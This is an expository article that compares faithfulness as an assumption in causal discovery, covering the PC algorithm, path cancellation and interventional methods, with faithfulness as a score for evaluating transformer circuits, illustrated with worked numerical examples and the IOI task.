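# Faithfulness in causal discovery and in circuit evaluation

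## Causal graphs, circuits and what it means to identify something

Faithfulness is a technical term with different meanings in two fields that study cause and effect. Causal discovery is the branch of statistics that tries to work out from data which variables cause which. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) says of its usual procedure that "a critical assumption for the first step is faithfulness". This is an assumption about the process that generated the data. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, and a circuit is a part of such a network. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compares two methods of searching for circuits, EAP and EAP-IG, and reports that "circuits found using EAP-IG are more faithful than those found using EAP". The researchers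 measured faithfulness by switching off the rest of the network and checking how well the circuit still did the task.

Here, "causal faithfulness" refers to the assumption and "circuit faithfulness" to the measurement. Both use the same few ideas about graphs and interventions.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a directed graph without cycles whose arrows show which variables directly cause which. In a field where rain wets the soil and wet soil increases crop yield, the causal graph is R → S → Y, where R is rainfall, S is soil moisture and Y is yield. There is no arrow from R to Y because rain affects yield only through soil moisture in this example.

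A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which fixes its value from its direct causes and a noise term. In the version that Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, use, the noise terms are independent of one another. If we measure everything as a deviation from its usual level, one such model is:

R = N_R
S = R + N_S
Y = 2S + N_Y

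Let the three noise terms be normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The equations run in one direction only, so they set the value of S from R, not the reverse.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. Setting S to 2 is usually written do(S = 2). *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) explains that an intervention removes the arrows into the variable from the graph. Suppose a farmer finds that soil moisture is at 2. Rain was probably above normal, and its expected value in the model is 1. Suppose instead that the farmer brings the moisture to 2 with a hose. The expected rainfall is then 0, because watering a field doesn't change the weather. The expected yield is 4 in both cases. A farmer who ruins the crop with weedkiller sets the yield, Y, and neither the soil nor the rain changes. Interventions therefore reveal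 the direction of an arrow, which a correlation alone does not.

### d-separation

Even without interventions, data give clues about causal structure through independences between variables. Two variables may be independent outright, or they may become independent once we condition on a third, which means looking only at cases where the third has one particular value. d-separation is the graphical rule for determining which of these independences a causal graph implies, and we can explain it with three small structures.

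The rain example is a chain, R → S → Y. Rain and yield are correlated, but among fields with equally wet soil, rainfall gives no further information about yield, because with S fixed at s, the yield is 2s plus noise that is independent of rain. In a fork, one variable causes two others. For example, rain also raises the river's level, L, so S ← R → L is a fork. Soil moisture and river level rise together although neither affects the other, and at any fixed rainfall they are independent.

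The collider behaves the opposite way, because conditioning on a common effect can make independent causes dependent. Suppose the farmer irrigates on a schedule that ignores the weather, and let I be the amount of irrigation water, so that R → S ← I. Rain and irrigation are independent overall, but not among fields with equally wet soil. If S is exactly R + I and we look only at fields where S = 2, then R = 2 − I, so knowing one gives the other.

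For larger graphs, we only need a rule that combines these cases. In *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) call a path between two variables active, given a set of conditioning variables, if every collider on the path is in the set or has a descendant in it, and every other variable on the path is outside the set. They call two variables d-separated given that set when no path between them is active.

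The causal Markov condition is the assumption that every d-separation in the graph corresponds to an independence in the distribution. Kugler and colleagues point out that it holds by construction if a structural causal model of this kind generated the data. Causal faithfulness is the converse assumption, that the distribution contains no independences beyond those, and such a model does not guarantee it.

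Even under both assumptions, independence tests cannot distinguish some causal graphs, however much data we collect. For example, R → S → Y, R ← S ← Y and R ← S → Y all imply that R and Y are independent given S, and they imply no other independence. These three graphs form a Markov equivalence class, the set of causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences. The collider R → S ← Y implies a different independence and is the only graph in its class. The 25 possible causal graphs on three variables fall into 11 such classes.

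### A transformer as a graph

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, holds a vector of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total known as the residual stream, and later components read that total. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write one layer, without its biases and normalisation steps, as

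x_next = x + (sum of the heads' outputs on x) + (the MLP's output on x_mid),

where x_mid is the total after the heads have added their part.

Because the stream is a sum, we can split it into its terms and draw an edge from each component to every later component that reads its output. The resulting computation graph shows the known wiring of the network, with components as nodes and the signals between them as edges. Most circuit research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers, each containing 12 heads and one MLP. With the token input and the final output included, its graph has 158 nodes.

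The architecture alone determines the number of edges. A head has three inputs (its query, key and value). With layers numbered from 0, a head in layer l reads from the token input and from the 13 components in each of the l earlier layers, so each of its three inputs receives 1 + 13l edges. The 144 heads together receive 31,320 edges. The MLPs, which also read from the heads in their own layer, add 1,014, and the final output adds 157. The total is 32,491, the figure that Hanna and colleagues give.

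With one input per head instead of three, the same network would have 11,611 edges. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, rightly calls the level of detail a modelling choice. Researchers can also use single neurons as nodes, or a separate node for each head at each token position, so a circuit's size means little unless we know which graph was used.

A circuit is a subgraph of the computation graph that someone proposes as the part responsible for a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) also formally require it to contain at least one path from input to output.

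The computation graph is also a causal graph in the sense of the field example. McGrath and colleagues describe how the input text corresponds to the outside conditions, how a fixed function computes each activation from its parents, and how an intervention overwrites an activation and runs the rest of the computation forward from there.

### Ablation and the IOI task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced what became the standard test case for circuits, indirect object identification (IOI). The network reads an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and must predict the next word, "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The paper proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that does roughly this. Some heads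 detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

They mainly measured performance by the logit difference, the network's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences, the full network averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

Ablation replaces the signal from a component or an edge with zero, an average, or the value from another input. Later components read a sum, so something has to stand in for the missing term. To see what 26 heads can do without the other 118, an experimenter has to ablate those 118. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout, so their circuit never worked from heads alone.

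To see why the choice matters, suppose a head writes 10 on every sentence of this form, except that it writes 11 when a name occurs twice.

Zero ablation replaces 11 with 0. That removes the signal about the repeated name, but it also removes the constant 10, which later layers may depend on. Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation and found the results noisy.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference sentences. If those are ordinary IOI sentences, the average is 11, because they all repeat a name, and the ablation removes nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences of the same form with three different names, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Our head's average is then 10, so the ablation removes only the signal about repetition. In general, mean ablation keeps only what is constant across the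 reference sentences.

Resampling ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on one other input. For the invented head, a three-name sentence again gives 10. Resampling differs from averaging on a head that carries the identity of a name. The average blends many names into a value that perhaps no real sentence would produce, while resampling supplies one specific wrong name. The result of resampling therefore depends on which sentence the experimenter drew. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts and found that the effect varied a good deal from one replacement to another.

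Experimenters can also ablate single edges, which leaves a component's signal intact for some readers and replaces it for others. Hanna and colleagues do this with a corrupted copy of each sentence, in which a third name such as "Sally" takes the place of the second "John", so that "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely. They run the network on the original sentence but set the input of each node v to

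the sum, over all nodes u with an edge to v, of i·z_u + (1 − i)·z′_u.

Here i is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise, z_u is the output of u in the current run, and z′_u is its output on the corrupted sentence. The formula gives the ordinary run when the circuit contains every edge and the corrupted run when it contains none. Comparing the ablated network's performance with the full network's gives the circuit faithfulness score.

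Researchers disagree about which ablation is best. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours mean ablation and resampling because they keep the network closer to its usual range of activations. Chen and colleagues mostly use zero ablation, because replacement activations still carry much of the original information, and a circuit that works with them may fail without them. Both arguments seem right to the extent that they concern different properties. Resampling tests whether the circuit carries the information that distinguishes one IOI sentence from another, against a background of typical activations, while zero ablation tests whether the circuit works without that background.

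### Identification

Someone thinks of two numbers and reveals only that they add up to 10. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines a quantity as identifiable when exactly one value of it is compatible with what we observe. The two numbers are not identifiable, because they could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6. Their average is identifiable, because it is 5 for every pair that adds up to 10, so the same evidence can identify one quantity but not another.

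If we also learn that the first number exceeds the second by 2, the answer is 6 and 4. If we instead assume that the numbers are equal, the answer is 5 and 5, but it is only as reliable as that assumption. Now suppose we know that the sum is 10 and the product is 21. The numbers are 3 and 7, but we cannot tell which came first. The answer is unique only if we declare in advance that order does not matter. Similarly, independences cannot distinguish between the three tied graphs in the field example, because they can at best identify a Markov equivalence class, not a single graph. An answer is identified when the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only that answer, or one class of equivalent answers declared in advance.

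Goodness of fit is separate from identification. The guess "3 and 7" reproduces the sum of 10 exactly, and so does every other pair on the list. A perfect fit shows that a candidate is admissible, but not how many other candidates are.

Sampling error is also separate from identification. Suppose we learn the sum only from a noisy instrument that reads 9.8 one time and 10.3 the next. Averaging enough readings will bring us as close to 10 as we like, but it won't tell us what the two numbers are. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, asks whether we would know the answer if we knew the entire population from which the data come. If not, a larger sample won't help. Conversely, noisy readings of both the sum and the difference identify the two numbers, but a handful of readings will give only rough estimates.

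### Unknown graphs and known wiring

In causal discovery, researchers have to infer an unknown graph from data. For example, they may want to know whether an arrow runs from rain to soil moisture, but often have only measurements that they cannot repeat under altered conditions. In a trained network, the wiring is known before any experiment starts, and researchers try to find which part of it performs a given task.

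*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) explains that an intervention in the real world tests an unknown causal model, while interventions on single neurons show a link to everything downstream and so reproduce an architecture we already had. The direction of each link is also known, because later layers cannot affect earlier ones within a single pass. The network has none of the noise found in each equation of the field example, so an experimenter can run the same sentence through GPT-2 small twice, change one edge the second time, and attribute the whole difference in output to that edge.

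The difficulty is the number of candidates. Each of the 32,491 edges can be in or out of a circuit, which gives 2 to the power of 32,491 subgraphs, a number with more than 9,700 digits. A missing arrow also means something different in the two settings. Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph amounts to claiming that one variable has no direct effect on another, whereas for a circuit edge the claim is that the behaviour survives when something else replaces the edge's signal. The omitted edge is still in the network and may be carrying a signal on the sentences the experimenter tested.

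## Faithfulness as an assumption in causal discovery

To learn a causal graph from observational data, we have to infer arrows from conditional independences. Under the causal Markov condition, if a set of variables C d-separates A from B in the graph, then A and B are independent given C. Causal faithfulness is the converse assumption that if A and B are independent given C, then C d-separates A from B. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines built their discovery algorithms on these two assumptions.

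An arrow joins two variables exactly when no set of other variables d-separates them. So if two variables stay dependent whatever we condition on, the causal Markov condition implies an arrow between them. It never implies that an arrow is missing, because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences and so satisfies the condition with any distribution. To infer that an arrow is missing, we need causal faithfulness, which lets us infer d-separation from independence.

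### The PC algorithm

The best-known algorithm of this kind is PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. We can trace it on the field example with scheduled irrigation (I) included, where the true graph is R → S ← I plus the arrow S → Y. Suppose we do not know this graph but have enough data to answer every question about independence correctly.

PC begins with an undirected edge between every pair of variables, six in all, and tests whether each can be deleted. It first tests each pair without conditioning. R and I are independent, so PC deletes their edge and records the empty set as their separating set. The other five pairs are dependent. PC then conditions on one variable at a time and finds that R and Y are independent given S, as are I and Y. It deletes both edges and records {S} as the separating set for each pair. The edges R–S, I–S and S–Y remain after all the tests.

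To find directions, PC examines each trio in which two variables share a neighbour but have no edge between them. R and I share the neighbour S. If S were the middle of a chain or the source of a fork, R and I would become independent only once we conditioned on S, but PC found them independent without conditioning on S. S must therefore be a collider, R → S ← I. The set recorded for R and Y contains S, so S is not a collider between them. The last edge must then be S → Y, because an arrow from Y to S would make S a collider. PC has now recovered the whole graph.

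Every deletion in this procedure relies on causal faithfulness, as does inferring a collider from the recorded set. PC also assumes there are no hidden common causes. If an unmeasured variable affects two measured ones, they remain dependent, and PC keeps an edge between them even though neither affects the other.

PC saves effort by trying small conditioning sets first and conditioning only on current neighbours, but the number of tests can still grow exponentially with the number of neighbours a variable has. Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026) proved in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* that no method based on such tests can avoid exponential growth entirely. If a graph contains s variables that are all joined to one another by edges whose direction the independences do not determine, any method needs at least 2^s − s − 1 tests.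 For s = 10 that is 1,013 tests, each of which can give a wrong result on a finite sample.

### Why PC returns a class of graphs

If irrigation is removed from the data, the true graph is R → S → Y, and PC finds only one independence, between R and Y given S. It deletes the edge R–Y and establishes that S is not a collider, but it cannot orient the remaining edges. Its output is R – S – Y without arrowheads, which represents the Markov equivalence class of two chains and a fork.

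More data would not help. The model from the previous section runs from rain to yield. The following equations, also with independent normal noise, run the opposite way:

Y = M_Y, with variance 9
S = (4/9)Y + M_S, where M_S has variance 2/9
R = (1/2)S + M_R, where M_R has variance 1/2

Both sets of equations generate the same joint distribution, and each satisfies causal faithfulness with respect to its own graph. They differ only in their predictions about interventions. Under the reversed equations, a farmer who raises soil moisture by 2 with a hose also raises expected rainfall by 1.

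Two causal graphs belong to the same Markov equivalence class when they have the same adjacencies and the same colliders between non-adjacent parents. Colliders make a class small, and random test graphs usually have plenty of them. Kugler and colleagues show that this can make a method look better than it is. FLOP, an algorithm that tries to recover only the class, did well on random graphs with 50 variables, where few edges remained undirected. On chains of 50 variables without colliders, where each class contains 50 graphs, FLOP still found the right adjacencies but oriented the edges at random.

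### A cancellation worked through

Take three new variables, again with independent normal noise of variance 1:

X = N_X
Y = 2X + N_Y
Z = 3Y − 6X + N_Z

The true graph has all three arrows, X → Y, Y → Z and X → Z. Raising X by one unit raises Y by 2, which raises Z by 6, while the direct arrow lowers Z by 6. If we substitute the equation for Y into the equation for Z, the X terms cancel, leaving Z = 3N_Y + N_Z. X and Z are therefore independent, even though X affects Z both directly and through Y. The correlations are as follows.

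| Pair | Correlation | Correlation given the third variable |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Y and Z | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| X and Z | 0 | −0.94 |

PC tests X and Z without conditioning, finds them independent and deletes the edge between them, so it never computes the −0.94 in the last column. X and Z still share the neighbour Y, and the set that separated them is empty, so PC makes Y a collider and returns X → Y ← Z. The cancellation therefore makes PC omit one arrow and reverse another.

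The output gives no sign of the error. The collider graph implies that X and Z are independent and implies no other independence. The table shows the same pattern, so the distribution is causally faithful to the wrong graph. The wrong graph can also reproduce the true joint distribution exactly, if Z has variance 10 and Y = 2X + 0.3Z + noise of variance 0.1.

An experiment on Y would expose the mistake, because setting Y to 1 gives Z an expected value of 3 in the true model and 0 in the wrong one. An experiment on X alone would not, because both graphs predict that changing X leaves Z unchanged.

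Knowing the order of the variables would also have prevented the error. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) points out that with a known order, a single test for each pair is enough. If we know that X comes first and Z last, we can test for X → Z by checking whether X and Z are dependent given Y. Their correlation given Y is −0.94, which is easy to detect. PC is vulnerable because it is not given the order and removes the edge between two variables if any conditioning set it tests makes them independent.

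Near-cancellation can also cause errors. Changing −6 to −5.9 makes Z equal to 0.1X + 3N_Y + N_Z. The distribution now satisfies causal faithfulness with respect to the true graph, but the correlation between X and Z is only about 0.03. A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level needs roughly 8,000 samples to detect it with 80 per cent power. With 1,000 samples, the test fails to detect it about five times in six, and PC then deletes the edge.

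### The measure-zero argument

The standard defence of causal faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. If a, b and c are the coefficients of X → Y, Y → Z and X → Z, the covariance of X and Z is ab + c, which is zero only when c = −ab. The triples (a, b, c) that satisfy this equation form a surface in three-dimensional space. A surface has no volume, so coefficients drawn from any smooth probability distribution fall on it with probability zero.

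*Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (Meek, 1995) gives the general version. If the graph does not imply an independence, that independence holds only where some polynomial in the parameters equals zero. The polynomial is not zero everywhere, so its solutions have measure zero. A graph with finitely many variables has finitely many such independences, so the set of parameters where at least one of them holds also has measure zero. Meek credits Spirtes and colleagues with the theorem for normal distributions and proves it for discrete variables.

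*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) contains a similar theorem that does not assume a parametric family. Among all distributions that satisfy the causal Markov condition for a given graph, those that violate causal faithfulness are nowhere dense. There are causally faithful distributions arbitrarily close to any that violates the condition, and a causally faithful distribution remains so under any small enough change.

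These theorems hold, but applying them requires assuming that no constraint relates the coefficients to one another. The same reasoning would also rule out a missing arrow from X to Z, because c = 0 has probability zero under a smooth distribution too, and a discovery algorithm would then have nothing to discover. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, describe the usual answer to this problem, which is that causal mechanisms are autonomous and many variables have no mechanism connecting them, so an exact zero is plausible in a way that c = −ab is not. This answer seems reasonable, but it depends on a view of how the world is structured that the theorems do not establish.

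Meek also noted that the result applies only to the true distribution. He suggested that the interesting difficulties in learning from samples come from near-violations of faithfulness.

### Near-violations in large graphs

The numerical example shows why. If we replace −6 by −6 + d for some small d, the required sample size is roughly 78/d², which is about 8,000 for d = 0.1 and 780,000 for d = 0.01. For any fixed nonzero d, PC eventually gets the right answer as the sample grows, but no single sample size is large enough for every nonzero d. In statistical terms, PC is pointwise consistent but not uniformly consistent.

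Researchers who want a uniform guarantee therefore assume the strong version of causal faithfulness, which requires every dependence that the graph allows to have a partial correlation above some threshold λ. The models that violate this assumption have nonzero volume, because each surface of exact cancellation thickens into a slab. Uhler and colleagues set out to measure that volume. Even the graph in our example has six cancellation surfaces, one for each pair of variables with and without conditioning on the third, and the number rises quickly as variables are added.

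They generated random graphs with 10 variables and an average of two neighbours each, drew the coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1, and counted how often at least one dependence fell below the threshold. The table gives the sample sizes that a single test needs for 80 per cent power at the threshold.

| Threshold λ | Samples needed | Share of models with a weaker dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 780 | nearly all |
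| 0.01 | about 78,000 | about 0.9 |
| 0.001 | about 7.8 million | about 0.7 |

The share is much larger when parallel routes connect variables. For trees, in which only one route connects any two variables, Uhler and colleagues proved that the share is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1), where p is the number of variables. With 10 variables and λ = 0.01, that lower bound is about 9 per cent. If one of the 10 variables instead affects another through the remaining eight, each on a separate route, their lower bound exceeds 99.99 per cent. Excluding weak effects did little to help in this second case. Even when every coefficient was at least 0.75 in size, large effects could still cancel across the many routes between variables.

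The shares depend on how the coefficients were drawn. More weight near −1 and 1 would lower them, and more weight near zero would raise them. They also count any model with even one weak dependence, and PC does not run every test, so they do not measure how wrong PC's output would be. When Uhler and colleagues counted only dependences between adjacent variables, with the conditioning sets that PC might use, the share fell slightly. The remaining share is enough to undermine the measure-zero argument as a defence of discovery from finite data, at least for graphs with many parallel routes.

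### Regulation and determinism

Some systems make causal effects cancel. Suppose the farmer stops following a schedule and installs a rain gauge, so that irrigation makes up for missing rain: I = −R + N_I. Soil moisture is still S = R + I + N_S, which now simplifies to N_I + N_S. Rain and soil moisture are now independent, and PC returns R → I ← S. This graph wrongly implies that soil moisture affects irrigation and that neither rain nor irrigation affects soil moisture. The farmer chose the coefficient −1 to keep soil moisture steady, so the cancellation is not a coincidence.

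Andersen (2013), in *When to Expect Violations of Causal Faithfulness and Why It Matters*, argues that complex evolved systems are highly likely to violate causal faithfulness because they contain mechanisms that maintain an equilibrium. Andersen adds that near violations can cause the same problems for inference. In a genetic example from Mazaheri and colleagues, gene A affects gene C directly and also acts on gene B, which compensates when A is suppressed and keeps the expression of C stable.

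*When Dependence Disappears* extends the concern to nonlinear dynamical systems, whose structure can produce dependences too weak to distinguish from independence in a finite sample. All three cases undercut the premise that coefficients are drawn from a smooth distribution. The measure-zero theorem remains true, but the coefficients of a regulated system are not drawn at random.

Exact functional relations can violate causal faithfulness without any cancellation. If one variable is a function of others, it adds no information about anything else once those others are known, and this creates independences that the graph may not imply. Bornschein, Chiappa and colleagues (2021), in *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks*, give an example with prime numbers. Choose a random prime A, then a random prime B at least as large as A, and let C be their product. The graph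 has arrows A → B, A → C and B → C and implies no independence. But C determines both primes. If C is 15, for example, A must be 3 and B must be 5. Once C is known, learning one prime adds no information about the other, so A and B are independent given C.

A search based on causal faithfulness would delete the edge A–B and return A – C – B without directions. Every graph in that class has an arrow from the product, C, to at least one of its factors. Bornschein and colleagues observe that these graphs have fewer arrows than the true graph but require a mechanism that factorises integers, whereas the true graph needs only multiplication. Their scoring method accounts for the complexity of the mechanisms, so it can rank the true graph higher. Deterministic relations are common in engineered systems, including inside neural networks.

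### Violations that leave a trace

We can test part of causal faithfulness. Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang (2006), in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, isolated the two parts that PC uses:

- Adjacency-faithfulness: if an arrow joins two variables, they are dependent whatever we condition on.
- Orientation-faithfulness: if two non-adjacent variables share a neighbour, they are dependent given every set that includes the neighbour when it is a collider, and given every set that leaves it out when it is not.

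Ramsey and colleagues showed that if adjacency-faithfulness holds, the data can reveal a failure of orientation-faithfulness. Such a failure can occur when someone writes a letter in red or blue ink and the recipient responds only to the words. The choice of ink (A) affects the letter (B), and the letter affects the reply (C), so the graph is A → B → C. But the ink and the reply are independent, both unconditionally and given the letter. PC separates A from C with the empty set, so it wrongly returns A → B ← C.

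A variant called conservative PC continues testing after it finds that the empty set separates A and C. It tries the other sets of neighbours and finds that {B} separates them too. Under orientation-faithfulness, the empty set and {B} cannot both separate A and C. If B were a collider, conditioning on it would make A and C dependent, and if B were not a collider, A and C would be dependent without conditioning on it. Conservative PC therefore marks the trio as ambiguous and leaves it without arrowheads.

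Even in simulations where causal faithfulness held, conservative PC produced significantly fewer false arrowheads than PC on realistic sample sizes, while finding almost as many true ones. It was also nearly as fast. Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, connect this robustness to the problem of uniform consistency. A near-violation of faithfulness can mislead PC in the same way as an exact one, and conservative PC's additional checks guard against both.

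Some failures of adjacency-faithfulness can also be detected from the data. For example, a hallway lamp may be on when exactly one of its two switches is up. If we set each switch by flipping a fair coin, the position of either one alone gives no information about the lamp. All three pairs of variables are independent, so PC deletes every edge. But once we know that the lamp is on, we can infer the position of one switch from the other. No graph that makes all three pairs independent, including the empty graph PC returns, allows this dependence.

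*Reliable Causal Discovery with Improved Exact Search and Weaker Assumptions* (2022) explains, for orientation-faithfulness, that a violation is detectable when the distribution is not causally faithful to any graph. The violation in the model with coefficients 2, 3 and −6 is not detectable, because the distribution is causally faithful to X → Y ← Z. Conservative PC would make the same mistake as PC. It would check whether {Y} separates X from Z, find a correlation of −0.94 given Y, and treat that as confirmation of a collider.

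Zhang and Spirtes identified triangle-faithfulness as the part of the faithfulness assumption that we cannot test. It applies only to three variables that are all joined to one another. If the middle variable of a path X–Y–Z is not a collider, X and Z must be dependent given any set that excludes Y. If Y is a collider, they must be dependent given any set that includes it. *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016) reports their theorem that, given the causal Markov condition, triangle-faithfulness, and a minimality condition that excludes superfluous arrows, every remaining violation of causal faithfulness is detectable. Our numerical example is a triangle with a non-collider in the middle, so it violates triangle-faithfulness, which the theorem has to assume.

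A given algorithm may miss a faithfulness violation that is detectable in principle. *Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables* (2023) notes that adjacency-faithfulness and orientation-faithfulness can both hold while causal faithfulness fails, and that conservative PC does not mark such cases. In a chain A → B → C → D, for example, A and D might be independent even though every shorter stretch of the chain shows the expected dependences. This particular violation is harmless because there is no arrow between A and D, so PC is right to delete the edge between them.

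### Assuming less

A weaker version of the assumption relates the size of a correlation to the size of the effect behind it. In the linear version that Soares and colleagues describe, the correlation between two variables must be at least k times the size of the direct effect. The model with a direct effect of −5.9 has a correlation of 0.03, so any k above about 0.005 would rule it out. A weak correlation would still be acceptable if the direct effect were also weak.

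Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects Under The k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, apply a requirement of this kind to triangles. They obtain a uniform guarantee from an assumption considerably weaker than the strong version of causal faithfulness but, as Uhler and colleagues note, the procedure sometimes returns "undecidable". A self-regulating system can still violate the assumption, because good regulation leaves almost no correlation between two variables even when one has a large effect on the other.

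Soares and colleagues propose learning from experience how correlation relates to causal effect. Their naturalness assumption is that the strength of an observed association limits the strength of the causal dependence behind it, but they leave the exact limit open. Suppose a hospital has records of a drug and of recovery but has run no trial. Sicker patients receive the drug more often, and because the records omit severity of illness, this could hide a real benefit and make the drug and recovery look independent. Under causal faithfulness, we would conclude that the drug has no effect. Soares and colleagues would instead look at similar hospitals that did run randomised trials, estimate how far associations and effects differed there, and use the result to bound the effect at this hospital.

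To use the method, the researcher has to give up causal faithfulness as a universal principle and name the family of problems to which the experience applies. Without trustworthy trials from that family, the answer depends on the researcher's prior. So far the method also covers only the effect of one treatment on one outcome, with covariates that neither of them causes. For that task, though, it replaces the argument that cancellations are improbable with evidence about how often they happen.

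Kugler and colleagues ask why causal faithfulness became the default. They compare it with covariance-faithfulness, which requires every zero partial correlation, rather than every independence, to match a d-separation. Covariance-faithfulness identifies the Markov equivalence class just as well. The two assumptions coincide for normal distributions, but in general neither implies the other. For example, let X₂ = X₁ + N₂ and X₃ = 2X₁ − X₂ + N₃, where the noise is not normal and X₁ and N₂ have equal variance. X₂ and X₃ then have zero correlation, which violates covariance-faithfulness, but they are dependent, and causal faithfulness holds.

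The original measure-zero argument supports both assumptions equally, because it concerned linear models with normal noise, where the two are the same. Kugler and colleagues conclude that the preference for causal faithfulness rests on convention. They ask researchers to state why they prefer one untestable assumption to another and when each is likely to fail, and to design benchmarks that stress the assumptions. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) is such a benchmark for time series. It moves the coefficients step by step towards complete cancellation, or shrinks the effects towards zero, and records how each method's errors grow. In about 30 million runs covering 33 kinds of violation, ten methods differed in which violations they could tolerate.

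### Discovery by intervention

If experiments are possible, we no longer need to assume that effects along different routes never cancel. Mazaheri and colleagues replace causal faithfulness with an assumption they call intervention-immediacy faithfulness. A variable's most immediate children are those it affects by a direct arrow and by no other route. The assumption is that intervening on a variable changes the distribution of each of its most immediate children, even when the experimenter holds other variables fixed. The effect reaches these children by only one route, so no effect along another route can cancel it.

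In the example with coefficients 2, 3 and −6, Y is a most immediate child of X, but Z is not. Their algorithm first intervenes on each variable separately. Changing X shifts Y but not Z, and changing Y shifts Z, so the algorithm infers that X comes before Y and Y before Z. It provisionally adds an arrow from X to Z, since X might also affect Z directly. It then changes X while holding Y fixed. Each unit increase in X now lowers Z by 6, so the algorithm keeps the arrow. In a simple chain, Z would not change at this step, and the algorithm would delete the arrow.

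The near-violation also stops being a problem. With −5.9 in place of −6, changing X by one unit while holding Y fixed moves Z by 5.9 times the standard deviation of its noise. A handful of trials would reveal an arrow that takes thousands of samples to find by passive observation. Mazaheri and colleagues prove that in linear models the strong version of their assumption, stated for average values, only requires every coefficient to be at least λ in absolute value, however the routes combine.

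They tested the method on 30 random graphs with 10 variables and about 25 directed edges each, using 1,000 samples per intervention. With strong interventions and no limit on how many variables they could fix at once, the recovered graph differed from the true one by about 4 edges on average. When they built path cancellation into the models, two methods that rely on independence tests made between 15 and 19 errors, while their method still recovered most of the structure. Their method lost its advantage when the interventions were only as large as the noise.

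The method can require interventions on many variables at once, because interventions on single variables cannot distinguish the chain X → Y → Z from the same chain with an extra arrow X → Z. The method also assumes no hidden common causes. In fields such as environmental and social science, the necessary experiments are often impossible or unethical.

The weaker assumption can also fail, as it does for the hallway lamp. If we fix one switch in the up position and still set the other by coin toss, the lamp is still on half the time. The algorithm detects no change from fixing either switch, so it adds no provisional arrow and never runs the experiment that would reveal the connection, which is to hold one switch fixed and flip the other.

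## Faithfulness as a score for circuits

Anyone who proposes a circuit can measure its faithfulness by experiment. There are several formulas for comparing a circuit with the full network, and the same circuit can get very different scores depending on the formula, the prompts and the ablation.

### The procedure

The experimenter first chooses a task and a set of prompts. Many experiments pair each prompt with a corrupted copy that has a different correct answer. For subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet". The choice of copy partly determines what the experiment tests. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that if the corrupted copy of an IOI sentence contains a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over that random one, rather than producing the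 right name. The network must also be able to do the task. GPT-2 small gets 92 per cent of the benchmark's IOI sentences right but only 6 per cent of its simple multiple-choice questions, so there would be little point in looking for a multiple-choice circuit in that model.

The next choice is the output measure. For IOI it is usually the logit difference between the two names. In the Greater-Than task, the network is given "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and has to complete the year with a number above 41. Hanna and colleagues measure performance by adding the probabilities of the endings 42 to 99 and subtracting those of 00 to 41.

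The experimenter then runs the network with everything outside the circuit ablated. Components inside the circuit compute as usual, but ablation replaces some of their inputs, so their outputs can change too. A head that receives half its usual input and half replacements may do something it never does in the intact network.

The last step is to compare the output with that of the full network.

### Difference and ratio

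Wang and colleagues used a simple difference. They write F(C) for the average logit difference over IOI sentences when only the circuit C is intact, and F(M) for the average in the full network. Their score is

|F(M) − F(C)|,

and 0 is the best possible value. Their circuit scored 0.46. Since the full network averages 3.56, the gap is 13 per cent, and the circuit reaches 87 per cent of the network's performance.

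Differences are hard to compare across tasks, because a gap of 0.46 is small next to 3.56 and large next to 0.5. Hanna and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues therefore use a normalised ratio:

circuit faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the output measure and ∅ is the empty circuit, the network with everything ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and a score of 1 means it matches the full network on this measure.

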